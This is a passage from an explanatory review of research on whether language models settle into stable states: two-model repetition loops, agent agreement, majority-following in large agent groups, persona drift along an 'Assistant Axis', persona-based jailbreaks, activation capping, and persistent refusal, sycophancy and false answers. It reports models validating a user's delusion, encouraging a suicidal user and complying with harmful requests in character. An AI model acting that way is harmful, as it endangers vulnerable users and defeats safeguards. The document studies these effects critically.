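Two models can also fall into a repetition loop together. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues connected two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025). Each model received only the other's last output, at most 50 tokens, and continued it. The 50 conversations began with sentences from sources such as novels, news articles and scientific papers. Each lasted 25 turns, with both models writing once per turn.

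In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models ended up repeating the same or similar text. One conversation began with a sentence about train stations at night and moved on to coffee shops. Then one of the models wrote that it liked to go to the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office and so on, and the other continued in the same way. Some of the conversations that did not get stuck jumped abruptly to lists, numbers or code.

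These loops are much cruder than the narrowing in Kong and colleagues' groups, which kept using new words. The setup probably explains much of the difference. Base models aren't trained to hold a conversation, and in this replace loop, a repetitive passage becomes the next model's entire context. The passage persists only if both models copy it. But language models tend to copy text even when different companies have trained them on different data, so adding a second model does little to prevent repetition.

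The conversations pass a weak form of the convergence test because very different openings led to repetition, though not to the same phrase. Maiti and colleagues did not run either model with a copy of itself under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether mixing two models delayed the loops, sped them up or made no difference.

### How pairs come to agree

When models have to choose between two options, their agreement is easier to measure than the meaning of what they say. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model discuss a decision with no correct answer, such as whether a manager should put a goal ahead of avoiding harm. Personas in their instructions give them opposite opinions. They talk for ten rounds, and after every reply each copy states its current choice. The software removes this statement before passing the reply on,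 so the other copy sees only the arguments.

Simhi and colleagues first looked for agreement in the models' hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to detect whether a model was agreeing with its partner, then tracked the classifier's output through individual conversations. The output changed direction at more than half of the turns on average, while the models' stated choices changed much less often. A model's internal state in one conversation was therefore a poor guide to whether the pair was approaching agreement.

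The averages were much more regular. Let b be the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round, and a the chance that an agreeing pair falls out again. If these chances never change, the pair follows a Markov process with two states. Starting from disagreement, the share of pairs that agree after t rounds is

p(t) = π · (1 − λ^t), with π = b/(a + b) and λ = 1 − a − b

For example, if b = 0.2 and a = 0.05, then 20 percent of pairs agree after one round, 61 percent after five and 75 percent after ten. The share approaches 80 percent as the rounds continue. Across three open models and five sets of questions, this curve differed from the measured share by 7 percentage points on average. A constant share was off by 12 points, and a more complicated model that also used the round before last was off by 6.

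In this description, pairs keep moving between the two states, and only the share of pairs in each state settles. Agreement is therefore not an attractor that pairs enter permanently. In the example, it lasts 20 rounds on average.

But a smooth average doesn't prove that individual pairs behave this way. If half of the pairs agreed within a few rounds and never stopped agreeing, while the other half never agreed, the average would also rise and level off, at 50 percent, but each pair would have a permanent state. This is realistic because the models decoded greedily, so repeating a conversation with the same instructions should give the same result. The "chance" of agreeing therefore reflects differences between questions and personas as much as randomness. To decide between the two accounts, we would need to know whether pairs that have agreed for a long time are less likely to stop agreeing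 than pairs that have just begun to agree.

### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

In August 2026, news outlets reported that 1,000 AI agents had agreed on a meaningless choice without being told to. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, traces the story to a paper in *Science Advances*. In its preprint, which is nearly two years older and titled *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

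Half of the agents start with one opinion and half with another, and the opinions have arbitrary names such as "k" and "z". The program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents never exchange arguments and have no memory.

De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the balance of opinion m, the share supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

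P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses each of the two options with probability 1/2.

In a group of 50 where 30 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 1.5, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 65 percent, which is more than its current share of 60 percent, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.8, the probability is 58 percent, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1 because the slope of tanh(βm) at an even split equals 1 there.

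The balance stops changing on average when m = tanh(βm). When β is below 1, the only solution is an even split, and the balance tends to move toward it. When β is above 1, the balance tends to move away from an even split and toward one of two new attractors, one for each option. At β = 1.5, each attractor is a majority of about 93 percent. The same equation appears in a simple physics model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to align with the rest.

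Unanimity requires a stronger force. In a unanimous group, the chance that the next agent dissents is about exp(−2β), so about N · exp(−2β) of N agents would dissent if each chose once. This number falls below 1 when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this threshold, a large group would reach unanimity only through an extremely rare coincidence.

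The simulations are consistent with this. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a maximum group size at which it could easily agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. A group of 150 copies of Llama 3 70B, made to split whenever it failed to agree, kept breaking into smaller groups until the groups were stable.

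Few runs support the headline number. In the preprint, GPT-4 Turbo's average time to agree comes from five runs at most group sizes but only one run with 1,000 agents. The formula is better established, since De Marzo and colleagues checked it with other prompts, temperatures and opinion names. However, it no longer fit when the opinions were named "yes" and "no", because the models strongly preferred "yes".

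This experiment is more convincing evidence for attractors than most conversations are, because a single number largely describes the state of the group, and the attractors follow from a curve measured on the models. But the experiment is this simple because the agents have no arguments, memory or reason to prefer either option, so the list of other agents' choices is the only information each agent has. Following the majority under these conditions doesn't mean that a model would follow it when the majority is wrong.

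Researchers also disagree about why larger groups find it harder to agree. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the decline in β to the social content of the prompt, because the models did about equally well at simple counting tasks of different lengths. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) instead attributes the limit to perception. Models recognized a 75 to 25 percent majority at every group size, but had more trouble detecting a slim majority as the list grew longer. These limits may not apply to newer models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested some in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* and found that the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew.

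### When the options are not equal

De Marzo and colleagues removed small preferences for one name by randomly swapping the names during a run. If a preference remains, the two basins of attraction are no longer the same size. For example, if the preference adds 0.1 to βm in the formula, with β = 1.5, the point that separates the basins moves from an even split to about 40 percent support for the preferred option. A large group that starts evenly divided will then almost always end up with that option, but a few chance choices can still move a small group into the other basin.

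*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports such a transition in a related game, in which agents must agree on a word. Above a critical group size, the outcomes match a deterministic theory that identifies the basins of the competing words. According to City St George's, the London university involved in the work, the critical size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

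A group doesn't always settle on the word its members prefer. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes earlier experiments by Ashery and colleagues, in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for naming the same word. The groups sometimes agreed on words that a single agent rarely chose. In the later study, Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when asked individually, but groups of six or more settled on "gay". The group's choice therefore also depended on how the agents responded to one another.

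## Does a model's persona return to normal after it drifts?

In debates, each model tends to keep a recognizable style, even with a different model as its partner. Part of that consistency may come from the model's persona, the character it presents, by default a helpful assistant. Models can lose this persona in long conversations. For example, an assistant that starts out cautious may end up promising to be a lonely user's companion forever. If the persona is an attractor, the model should return to it once the conversation stops pushing it away. Experiments have shown that models drift and that ordinary requests can bring them back, but it's unclear whether they would return on their own.

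### How a text predictor gets a character

A base model has no fixed character. It can continue a sermon, a sales pitch or a villain's monologue, depending on what comes before. Post-training teaches it to continue a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, and to write the assistant's lines in a helpful, honest and harmless way. This makes the assistant the default character, though the model can still write many others.

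nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that this character is underspecified. As Ko and Geiping summarize the essay, nobody defined the assistant coherently, so patterns from the training data fill the gaps. One commenter on *the void* compares the task to co-writing a dialogue in which you play an alien called a xyzzy. You may know a lot about its planet, but you still have to make up what it says about its favorite video games, and then build on that. A long conversation could lead a model into many such gaps, and whatever it improvises there stays in the context.

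Another commenter, evhub, doubts that the pretraining text matters this much, because post-training applies far more pressure. Someone replied that many different characters would have behaved well throughout training, so the pressure doesn't determine which one the model ends up with. A third commenter suggests testing the essay's idea by training a base model to imitate one real person, who would be a fully specified character, and checking whether the model behaves more consistently. nostalgebraist had built a bot that imitated their own blog, but considers it a poor test, partly because its early versions used GPT-2.

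Some developers now describe a model's intended character in detail. Anthropic, for example, uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and sets out in it the values and behavior it intends Claude to have. Anthropic also warns there that Claude may not always live up to them. Experiments are needed to determine how firmly a model keeps to its intended character.

### Instructions that fade

Early experiments tested characters and rules assigned to a model. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, which gave it instructions at the start of the context, such as to reply only in French or to sound joyful.

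Afterwards, the researchers replaced the partner's message in each round with a test question and had the model answer it. A short program then scored how well the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the average score fell over the eight rounds. The models also began to follow their partner's instruction, which they could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suggest that the system prompt loses influence because the model's attention to it declines. In an attention head of a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Raising that share gave a better balance between following the instruction and general performance than two other remedies. This supports the explanation but doesn't show that declining attention caused all of the drift.

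These results could even be a sign of a strong default persona. A model that stops replying in French may be going back to its usual behavior. But the partner's instruction isn't part of the default persona, so at least some of the change came from imitating the conversation. To study drift from the default persona itself, researchers need a way to measure how close a model is to it.

### Finding the assistant inside the network

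In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed such a measure for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, including one about people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role, plus another 1,200 collected without a role.

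A second model judged whether each answer played the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the hidden states from a middle layer over the tokens of the answers that played the role. This produced one list of numbers for each role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes still identified as an AI.

They compared the roles using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants near one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans near the other. The default assistant was only 3 percent of the range from the evaluators' end, but at least 27 percent from either end along each of the next nine directions. The main difference between the roles was therefore how much they resembled the assistant.

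The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average hidden state without a role minus the average over all the fully played roles:

v = h(default) − h(roles)

The model's position on the axis is the dot product h · v, where h is its current hidden state. A high value means the state resembles the default assistant's.

Much of this axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the hidden states of base models and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often and a religious purpose less often. Post-training apparently builds the assistant from helpful human characters that the model learned during pretraining.

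Adding or subtracting the axis, a technique called steering, also changes how the finished models behave. Steering them slightly away from the assistant made them more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its own name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Their prose is reminiscent of the spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself, but Lu and colleagues did not study any Claude model.

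A model could return to its usual position on the axis without returning to its usual state, because the axis captures only a small part of that state. In ordinary chat responses, all the directions that distinguish the roles together account for 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the hidden states. Very different characters can also have similar positions on the axis. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

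### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations for each of four subjects, and repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant persona. They drifted much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI systems are conscious. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. The models drifted furthest when the user asked them to reflect on their own workings, demanded descriptions of inner experience, revealed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept them close to the assistant persona.

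Some of these conversations became dangerous. One user grew convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind.

Experiments with simulated users could miss some of the feedback that causes drift in real conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with human and simulated users. In conversations with people, a flattering message from either side predicted more flattery from the other in the next turn, but this pattern did not appear in the simulations. The simulated users also kept seeking a close relationship however the model responded, while the model gradually withdrew.

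### Pushed by each message or pulled back?

A model that drifts because of what the user says should move back when the user says something else. That alone doesn't make the persona an attractor. A thermometer's reading also moves back when the weather changes, but this is a driven response, meaning that the reading always follows the surrounding temperature.

The equation for the drift towards spiritual subjects also shows the difference here. Now x is the distance from the default persona, a is again the fraction that carries over, and the push from the latest message, u, replaces the constant bias:

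x(t) = a · x(t−1) + u(t)

If a = 0, x returns to 0 as soon as the pushes stop. If a = 0.8, x builds up over several turns, and when the pushes stop, it shrinks by a fifth each turn. The second case is closer to an attractor because the displacement persists from turn to turn, but the model still recovers from it. If a = 1, the model never recovers.

Lu and colleagues tried to predict the model's next position from the embedding of each of 15,000 user messages. The message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

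A model with no memory would produce about the same two numbers. Suppose a = 0, the latest message explains 65 percent of the variation in position, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5. The latest message then explains only 12 percent of the variation in the change, because the change also depends on the previous message.

But the analysis doesn't rule out memory. Lu and colleagues did not test how well the accumulated history or the previous position predicts the next position, so we can't compare either with the latest message. The latest message also reflects the history, since a user who has been confiding in a model for ten turns writes differently from one who has just started. The gradual drift in the therapy conversations could therefore come from a model that carries its state forward or from users whose messages become steadily more emotional.

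Another of their experiments kept the latest message the same and varied what came before. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further its first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it complied with the harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The first turn clearly affected the second, but the instruction to play the role was still in the context, so the model may have been following it the whole time, without any drift that would have faded by itself.

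The best example of a return is a conversation in which a user told Qwen to play a broker of information for insider trading. Qwen's position dropped below the assistant's normal range, and it answered unethical requests in character. The position rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and after several such questions it was back in the normal range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one, about a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

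Lu and colleagues say this demonstrates "an Assistant attractor". It does show that the change was reversible, even with the original instruction still in the context. But requests for explanations move a model towards the assistant persona, so the user may have pushed Qwen back. A more informative experiment would let a model drift, then continue with messages that have little effect in either direction, and send the same messages to a fresh copy. If the two models' personas started apart and gradually converged near the assistant, the drifted persona would be returning unaided.

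### Holding the model in place

Lu and colleagues also prevented drift by setting a lower limit c on the model's position, a method they call activation capping. If v has length 1, the rule is

h → h − v · min(h · v − c, 0)

When the position is above the limit, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the limit is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. The researchers applied the rule to every token in neighboring layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama, and set the limit close to the assistant's average position.

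They tested the method on 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a new persona. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a persona produced harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent and did not noticeably lower scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and limits, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

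They also replayed the dangerous conversations with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen was more cautious about whether it might be conscious and no longer encouraged the user's beliefs, and Llama recognized the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. Since they had altered only the models' hidden states, drift along the axis must have contributed to the original replies.

None of this shows that the persona is stable by itself. Capping keeps a model near the persona whether or not it would have returned on its own. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the assistant persona. The three models they studied are also much weaker than today's best and were not using step-by-step reasoning, so the persona may be more stable in newer models.

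### Drift that levels off

Even without a return to normal, drift might stop at some level. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it does. They studied how well models keep to a task, not a persona, and used GPT-4.1 as the standard for good behavior. At each turn, the tested model and GPT-4.1 receive the same conversation, and the divergence between their predictions is

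D = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is 0 if the two models' probabilities match for every token.

In one experiment, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In another, they played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Over about eight turns, D fluctuated but did not keep growing. When the researchers reminded the simulated customers of their goal, D fell by 6 to 12 percent on average, and a judge rated their replies as better aligned with that goal.

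To show that something pulls the models back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The average change in D is zero when D = −a/b. The table gives the fitted values, which appear to come from the rewriting task.

| Model | b without reminders | Level without reminders | b with reminders | Level with reminders |
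|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

All the slopes in the table are negative, and most are close to −1, which is what one would see if D varied randomly around an average, independently of the previous turn. Rolls of a die show the same pattern. After a six, the next roll is 3.5 on average, a change of −2.5. After a one, the average change is +2.5. A line fitted to these changes has a slope of −1 and a level of 3.5, even though nothing pulls the rolls back toward 3.5.

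The estimates are very uncertain because eight turns provide only seven changes. The slope of −2.44 would mean that the level is unstable, which is probably not the case. A deviation is multiplied by 1 + b each turn, so a deviation of 1 would become −1.44, then 2.07 and then −2.99. The reminders did not lower the estimated level for the 70B model, although Dongre and colleagues describe the effect as a consistent downward shift.

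The experiments provide evidence against runaway drift over short conversations. After a reminder, D dropped immediately for most models, and in some cases it then rose again. This is weak evidence that models return to their earlier level of drift after a reminder disturbs it.

### Trapped by the conversation?

A model's earlier behavior could also make it keep behaving the same way. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three behaviors within conversations: refusing a request, agreeing with the user out of sycophancy, and giving a false answer. They gave three open models series of similar questions, with 100 conversations per dataset, and recorded whether each answer showed the behavior.

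They treat this record as a Markov chain with two states, present and absent, and add the chances of staying in each state:

trace = P(present → present) + P(absent → absent)

If the previous answer makes no difference, the trace is 1. For example, a model that refuses with probability 0.7 regardless of its previous answer has a trace of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The average trace was 1.31, which indicates a weak trap because only about 31 percent of the previous answer's influence is left after one turn and 3 percent after three.

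Refusals persisted most. On one set of unsafe requests, a model refused again 90 percent of the time after a refusal and complied again 67 percent of the time after complying. At those rates, a run of refusals would last ten answers on average, compared with about four if the model refused equally often but independently of its previous answer.

But the order of the questions may explain much of this persistence. Simhi and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, and a model that refuses one request about explosives will probably refuse the next, even with no memory of the first. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They interpret this as evidence that the trap requires a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also reduce the persistence if it came from the similarity between consecutive questions.

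They therefore ran a further test with Llama-3.1-8B, comparing answers to the same question after different previous answers.

| Behavior and dataset | Trace, average of three models | Trace for the same question, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 |
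| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The columns are only roughly comparable, since the second covers one model and only the questions it answered both ways. Still, the traces for refusals are much closer to 1 when the question is the same. The conversation itself still seems to have a small effect. Two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 in the main setup, without this control or the refusal datasets.

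In the study, "trap" refers to the hidden states. Simhi and colleagues measured the angle between the average hidden state when a behavior was present and when it was absent. The angle was largest for refusals, at 34 to 67 degrees, and smallest for false answers, at 6 to 14 degrees. Across models and datasets, larger angles went with higher traces (correlation 0.78). But shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence and left the angles almost unchanged. A wide separation between two states can't be enough to trap a model if the model moves easily between them when the subject changes.

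This agrees with what Lu and colleagues found about personas. In both studies, the model's behavior depends strongly on what the user has just asked, and the evidence for a lasting internal state is much weaker.

### Retraining changes the rule

Fine-tuning can also change a persona, and starting a new conversation doesn't undo that change. Drift within a conversation affects only the model's state, which a new conversation resets. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which determine how every later conversation unfolds. Similarly, in the rule x → 0.5x + 1, changing x leaves the fixed point at 2, but replacing the 1 with a 2 moves it to 4. The two kinds of change can still look alike inside the network. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work on "persona vectors", which used similar directions in the hidden states to detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning.

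Fine-tuning can also show whether a single persona governs a model's behavior everywhere. If one did, training that changed the persona in one kind of situation should change it in the others. Jack Lindsey, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team who worked on the Assistant Axis, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

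This is evidence against a single global persona state, but it doesn't contradict the Assistant Axis. A model may keep the same general assistant manner across situations, which the axis measures, while its values and habits depend much more on the context. In that case, a model that returned to its usual position on the axis would sound like the assistant again but might still behave differently in the situation where it had drifted.

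## How can a stable state be told apart from chance and from the way it was measured?

When a model drifts and then sounds like its usual self again, a stable state may have pulled it back. But it could also have returned by chance, or the measurement could be too coarse to detect a lasting change. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to know how undisturbed runs behave. In Kaplanski's 30-step loops with gpt-4o-mini, each run that received foreign text was paired with an undisturbed run that had the same starting text.

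### Comparing each run with its twin

In the main experiment, the model had to continue a text naturally in an append loop. Each step added up to 120 tokens, or about 600 characters, and the loop kept the last 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski replaced the model's output with a passage of 20 to 400 tokens and let the loop continue. The passages came from late steps of other runs with a different kind of prompt, so they read like text such a loop could produce. Kaplanski tested eight passage lengths, with 200 runs for each.

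To define a run's state, Kaplanski took the embedding of the last 4,000 characters, compressed it to ten numbers and assigned it to one of 12 clusters. Three outcomes then measure the effect of the passage:

- Raw switching is the share of disturbed runs that end in a different cluster from their undisturbed twin.
- Net switching is raw switching minus the stochastic floor, which is how often two undisturbed twins end in different clusters.
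- Lasting departure is the share of runs that change cluster when the passage arrives and end outside the cluster they left. A stricter version requires them to end in the cluster they jumped to.

The floor turned out to be high. In 600 comparisons between undisturbed twins, about 35 percent ended in different clusters through random sampling alone.

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Net switching | Lasting departure, strict version |
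|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 points | 7% |
| 120 | 63% | 28 points | 9% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 points | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 points | 16% |

The result for 20 tokens would look like a considerable effect if we didn't know how often undisturbed twins differ. The raw switching rate reached 50 percent at about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. Three estimation methods gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 242. The interval is wide because there were only five kinds of prompt, and they seem to respond differently. In a smaller experiment, with ten runs for each kind of prompt and passage length, lengthening the passage from 20 to 200 tokens raised switching from 10 to 90 percent for philosophical prompts, but only from 30 to 40 percent for reflective ones.

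Net switching never exceeded 32 points, but it understates how many runs the passage redirected. Suppose that a share r of the runs ends up away from their twins because of the passage, and that the rest differ from their twins as often as before. Then

raw = r + (1 − r) · floor

With raw switching at 0.67 and the floor at 0.347, r is about 0.49, so on this assumption the longest passage redirected about half of the runs. A 40-token passage redirected slightly less than a quarter. The true shares could be higher because a redirected run can still land in its twin's cluster by chance.

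### Few runs came back

Of the 200 runs that received a 400-token passage, 69 changed cluster when it arrived and 131 did not. By the end, 32 of the 69 were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved on to another and 13 had returned to the original one. Runs therefore stayed in their original cluster more often than they left and returned to it. The measurement may explain part of this, because a 400-token passage fills only about 40 percent of the 4,000 characters that determine the cluster, and earlier text fills the rest.

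Kaplanski gives the rate of lasting departure at 400 tokens as about 36 percent, but these counts (56 of 200 runs) give 28 percent. In another version of the experiment, where the loop kept its full history, the rate was 53 percent at 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80 percent from 1,500 tokens. Kaplanski did not test passages that long with the shorter memory, so the highest figures for the two versions aren't directly comparable.

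Kaplanski concludes that a loop with a short memory loses the injected passage and drifts back. The results for 400-token passages don't fit this explanation well. The 14 replies after the injection add about 8,400 characters, so a passage of about 1,600 characters should still be within the last 12,000 characters at the end. Immediately after the injection, before either version had discarded any text, about 35 percent of the runs had jumped with the short memory and 68 percent with the full history. Of the runs that jumped, about four in five ended outside their original cluster in both versions, so the gap arose at the jump, where memory can't explain it. If Kaplanski fitted the clusters separately in each experiment, the different clusters could explain the gap.

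Staying away from the first attractor also doesn't show that a run has entered a second one. When the full history is kept in context, the passage remains there until the end of the run and can keep influencing the output.

### When the passage becomes the state

Replace loops looked fragile in the same kind of test. With 200 injected tokens, 98 percent of paraphrase loops and 92 percent of loops that summarized and negated a text ended in a different cluster from their twins.

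This follows almost directly from the update rule, because overwriting the output of a replace loop restarts the loop from the foreign passage. Moving the loop to another stable state in this way does not show that the first one was weak.

Kaplanski therefore tried a gentler disturbance, adding the passage in front of the current text for one step. The loop then discarded the passage and kept the model's output.

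| Loop | Switching when the passage overwrites the output | Switching when the model only sees the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Append, continue the text | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility disappeared. Kaplanski compares the three loops in the last column and suggests that replace loops erase the influence of the passage faster. But each figure comes from only 50 runs, and Kaplanski gives no stochastic floor for these experiments, meaning the rate at which undisturbed twins differ by chance. If that rate varies between the loops, chance alone could produce the same ranking. The floor of 35 percent from the main experiment may not apply here, because in another small test of the append loop, only 18 percent of runs differed from their twins even after an injection of random words.

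A long passage can cause a similar problem in an append loop. A passage of 1,500 tokens has about 6,000 characters, so immediately after the injection, the 4,000 characters that determine the cluster all come from the passage. In that condition 94 percent of runs "jumped", but the jump reflects the text of the passage rather than the model's response to it.

### Clusters that the algorithm creates

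All of these results depend on clusters, and a clustering algorithm can return clusters even when the data have none. Kaplanski mainly used k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance. It places that many centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps. It divides the data this way whether or not they contain separate groups.

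Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, use such clusters as evidence for attractors inside the network. They propose that a model's hidden state moves through a landscape whose valleys are attractor basins. To look for these valleys, they recorded the hidden states of six models during 100-token continuations and clustered them with k-means. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters, averaged 0.517 across 1,080 runs.

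A state that never settles can score higher than that. If a state drifts along a straight line at constant speed, its positions are evenly spread and form no groups, but k-means will still divide the line into equal parts. The silhouette score is then about 0.63 for two parts and 0.57 for four, the most common number of clusters in the study.

Zhang and colleagues report that the real runs had higher silhouette scores than versions with the states shuffled. But the score ignores order, so shuffling should leave it unchanged apart from random variation in the k-means procedure. Adding the score to their statistical model of text fluency raised the variation explained only from 54.7 to 54.8 percent. They did not push any hidden state out of its cluster to see whether it returned, so the clusters could be stages that a text passes through.

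The choice of clusters also changed Kaplanski's results. At 400 tokens, the strict measure of lasting departure was 16 percent with 12 clusters, 10 percent with four, and 39.5 percent with HDBSCAN, a method that identifies dense regions without a preset number of clusters. In a larger set of undisturbed continuation loops, HDBSCAN found only two dense regions. Many switches between the 12 clusters may therefore have been small moves within one region.

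### Embeddings that record style or subject

Even real clusters may reflect something other than where a loop settles. Ko and Geiping's separation scores raised this problem, since replies from one model can lie close together because they share its style. Kaplanski had a language model describe the clusters without telling it which kind of loop they came from. In continuation loops, the clusters differed mainly in register, such as sentimental storytelling or technical instruction. In paraphrase loops, they mostly reflected the kind of prompt and the subject, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve.

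This can make a loop appear to commit to its final state early. Kaplanski trained classifiers to predict a run's final cluster from its state at step 10, then tested them separately on new runs from the kinds of prompt used in training and on runs from other kinds of prompt.

| Loop | Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt | Accuracy on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Append, continue the text | 80% | 73% |
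| Replace, paraphrase | 90% | 60% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 91% | 63% |
| Dialogue between a curious user and an assistant | 60% | 34% |

The paraphrase loop looked more predictable than the continuation loop until the classifier was tested on new kinds of prompt. Much of the paraphrase loop's early "commitment" was the classifier detecting where the run had started. The accuracies in the last column are still well above the 8 percent expected from random guessing among 12 clusters, so some of the structure was shared across kinds of prompt.

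Results can also depend on the embedding model. Kaplanski measured recurrence, the share of pairs of steps with nearly the same embedding, excluding pairs close together in time. The continuation loop's recurrence was 0.29 with one embedding model and 0.10 with another. Both values are far below those of the two replace loops, which were at least 0.71 with every model. The broad contrast between the loops was therefore reliable, even though the individual values varied with the embedding model.

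### Runs that end too soon

A metastable state can look permanent in a short run, as some repetition loops do. Short runs can also show differences that later fade. In the full-history experiment, Kaplanski found that the share of runs still in the cluster they had jumped to did not rise steadily with the length of the passage. After 30 steps it was 51 percent for 1,500 tokens, 31 percent for 2,000 and 40 percent for 3,000. When Kaplanski continued the same runs for another 50 steps with the clusters kept fixed, the shares were 53, 46 and 46 percent. The remaining dip was small enough to be due to chance, so it is little evidence that the longer passages pushed the loop into a less stable region.

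The time left after a disturbance also matters. In the dialogue loop, 80 tokens of off-topic text led to 78 percent switching when injected at step 15, but only 52 percent when injected at step 25. Kaplanski interprets this as the conversation becoming harder to redirect. But the later injection had only four steps to take effect before the run ended, so testing this interpretation would require running both conditions for the same number of steps after the injection.

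### A prompt that keeps pushing the same way

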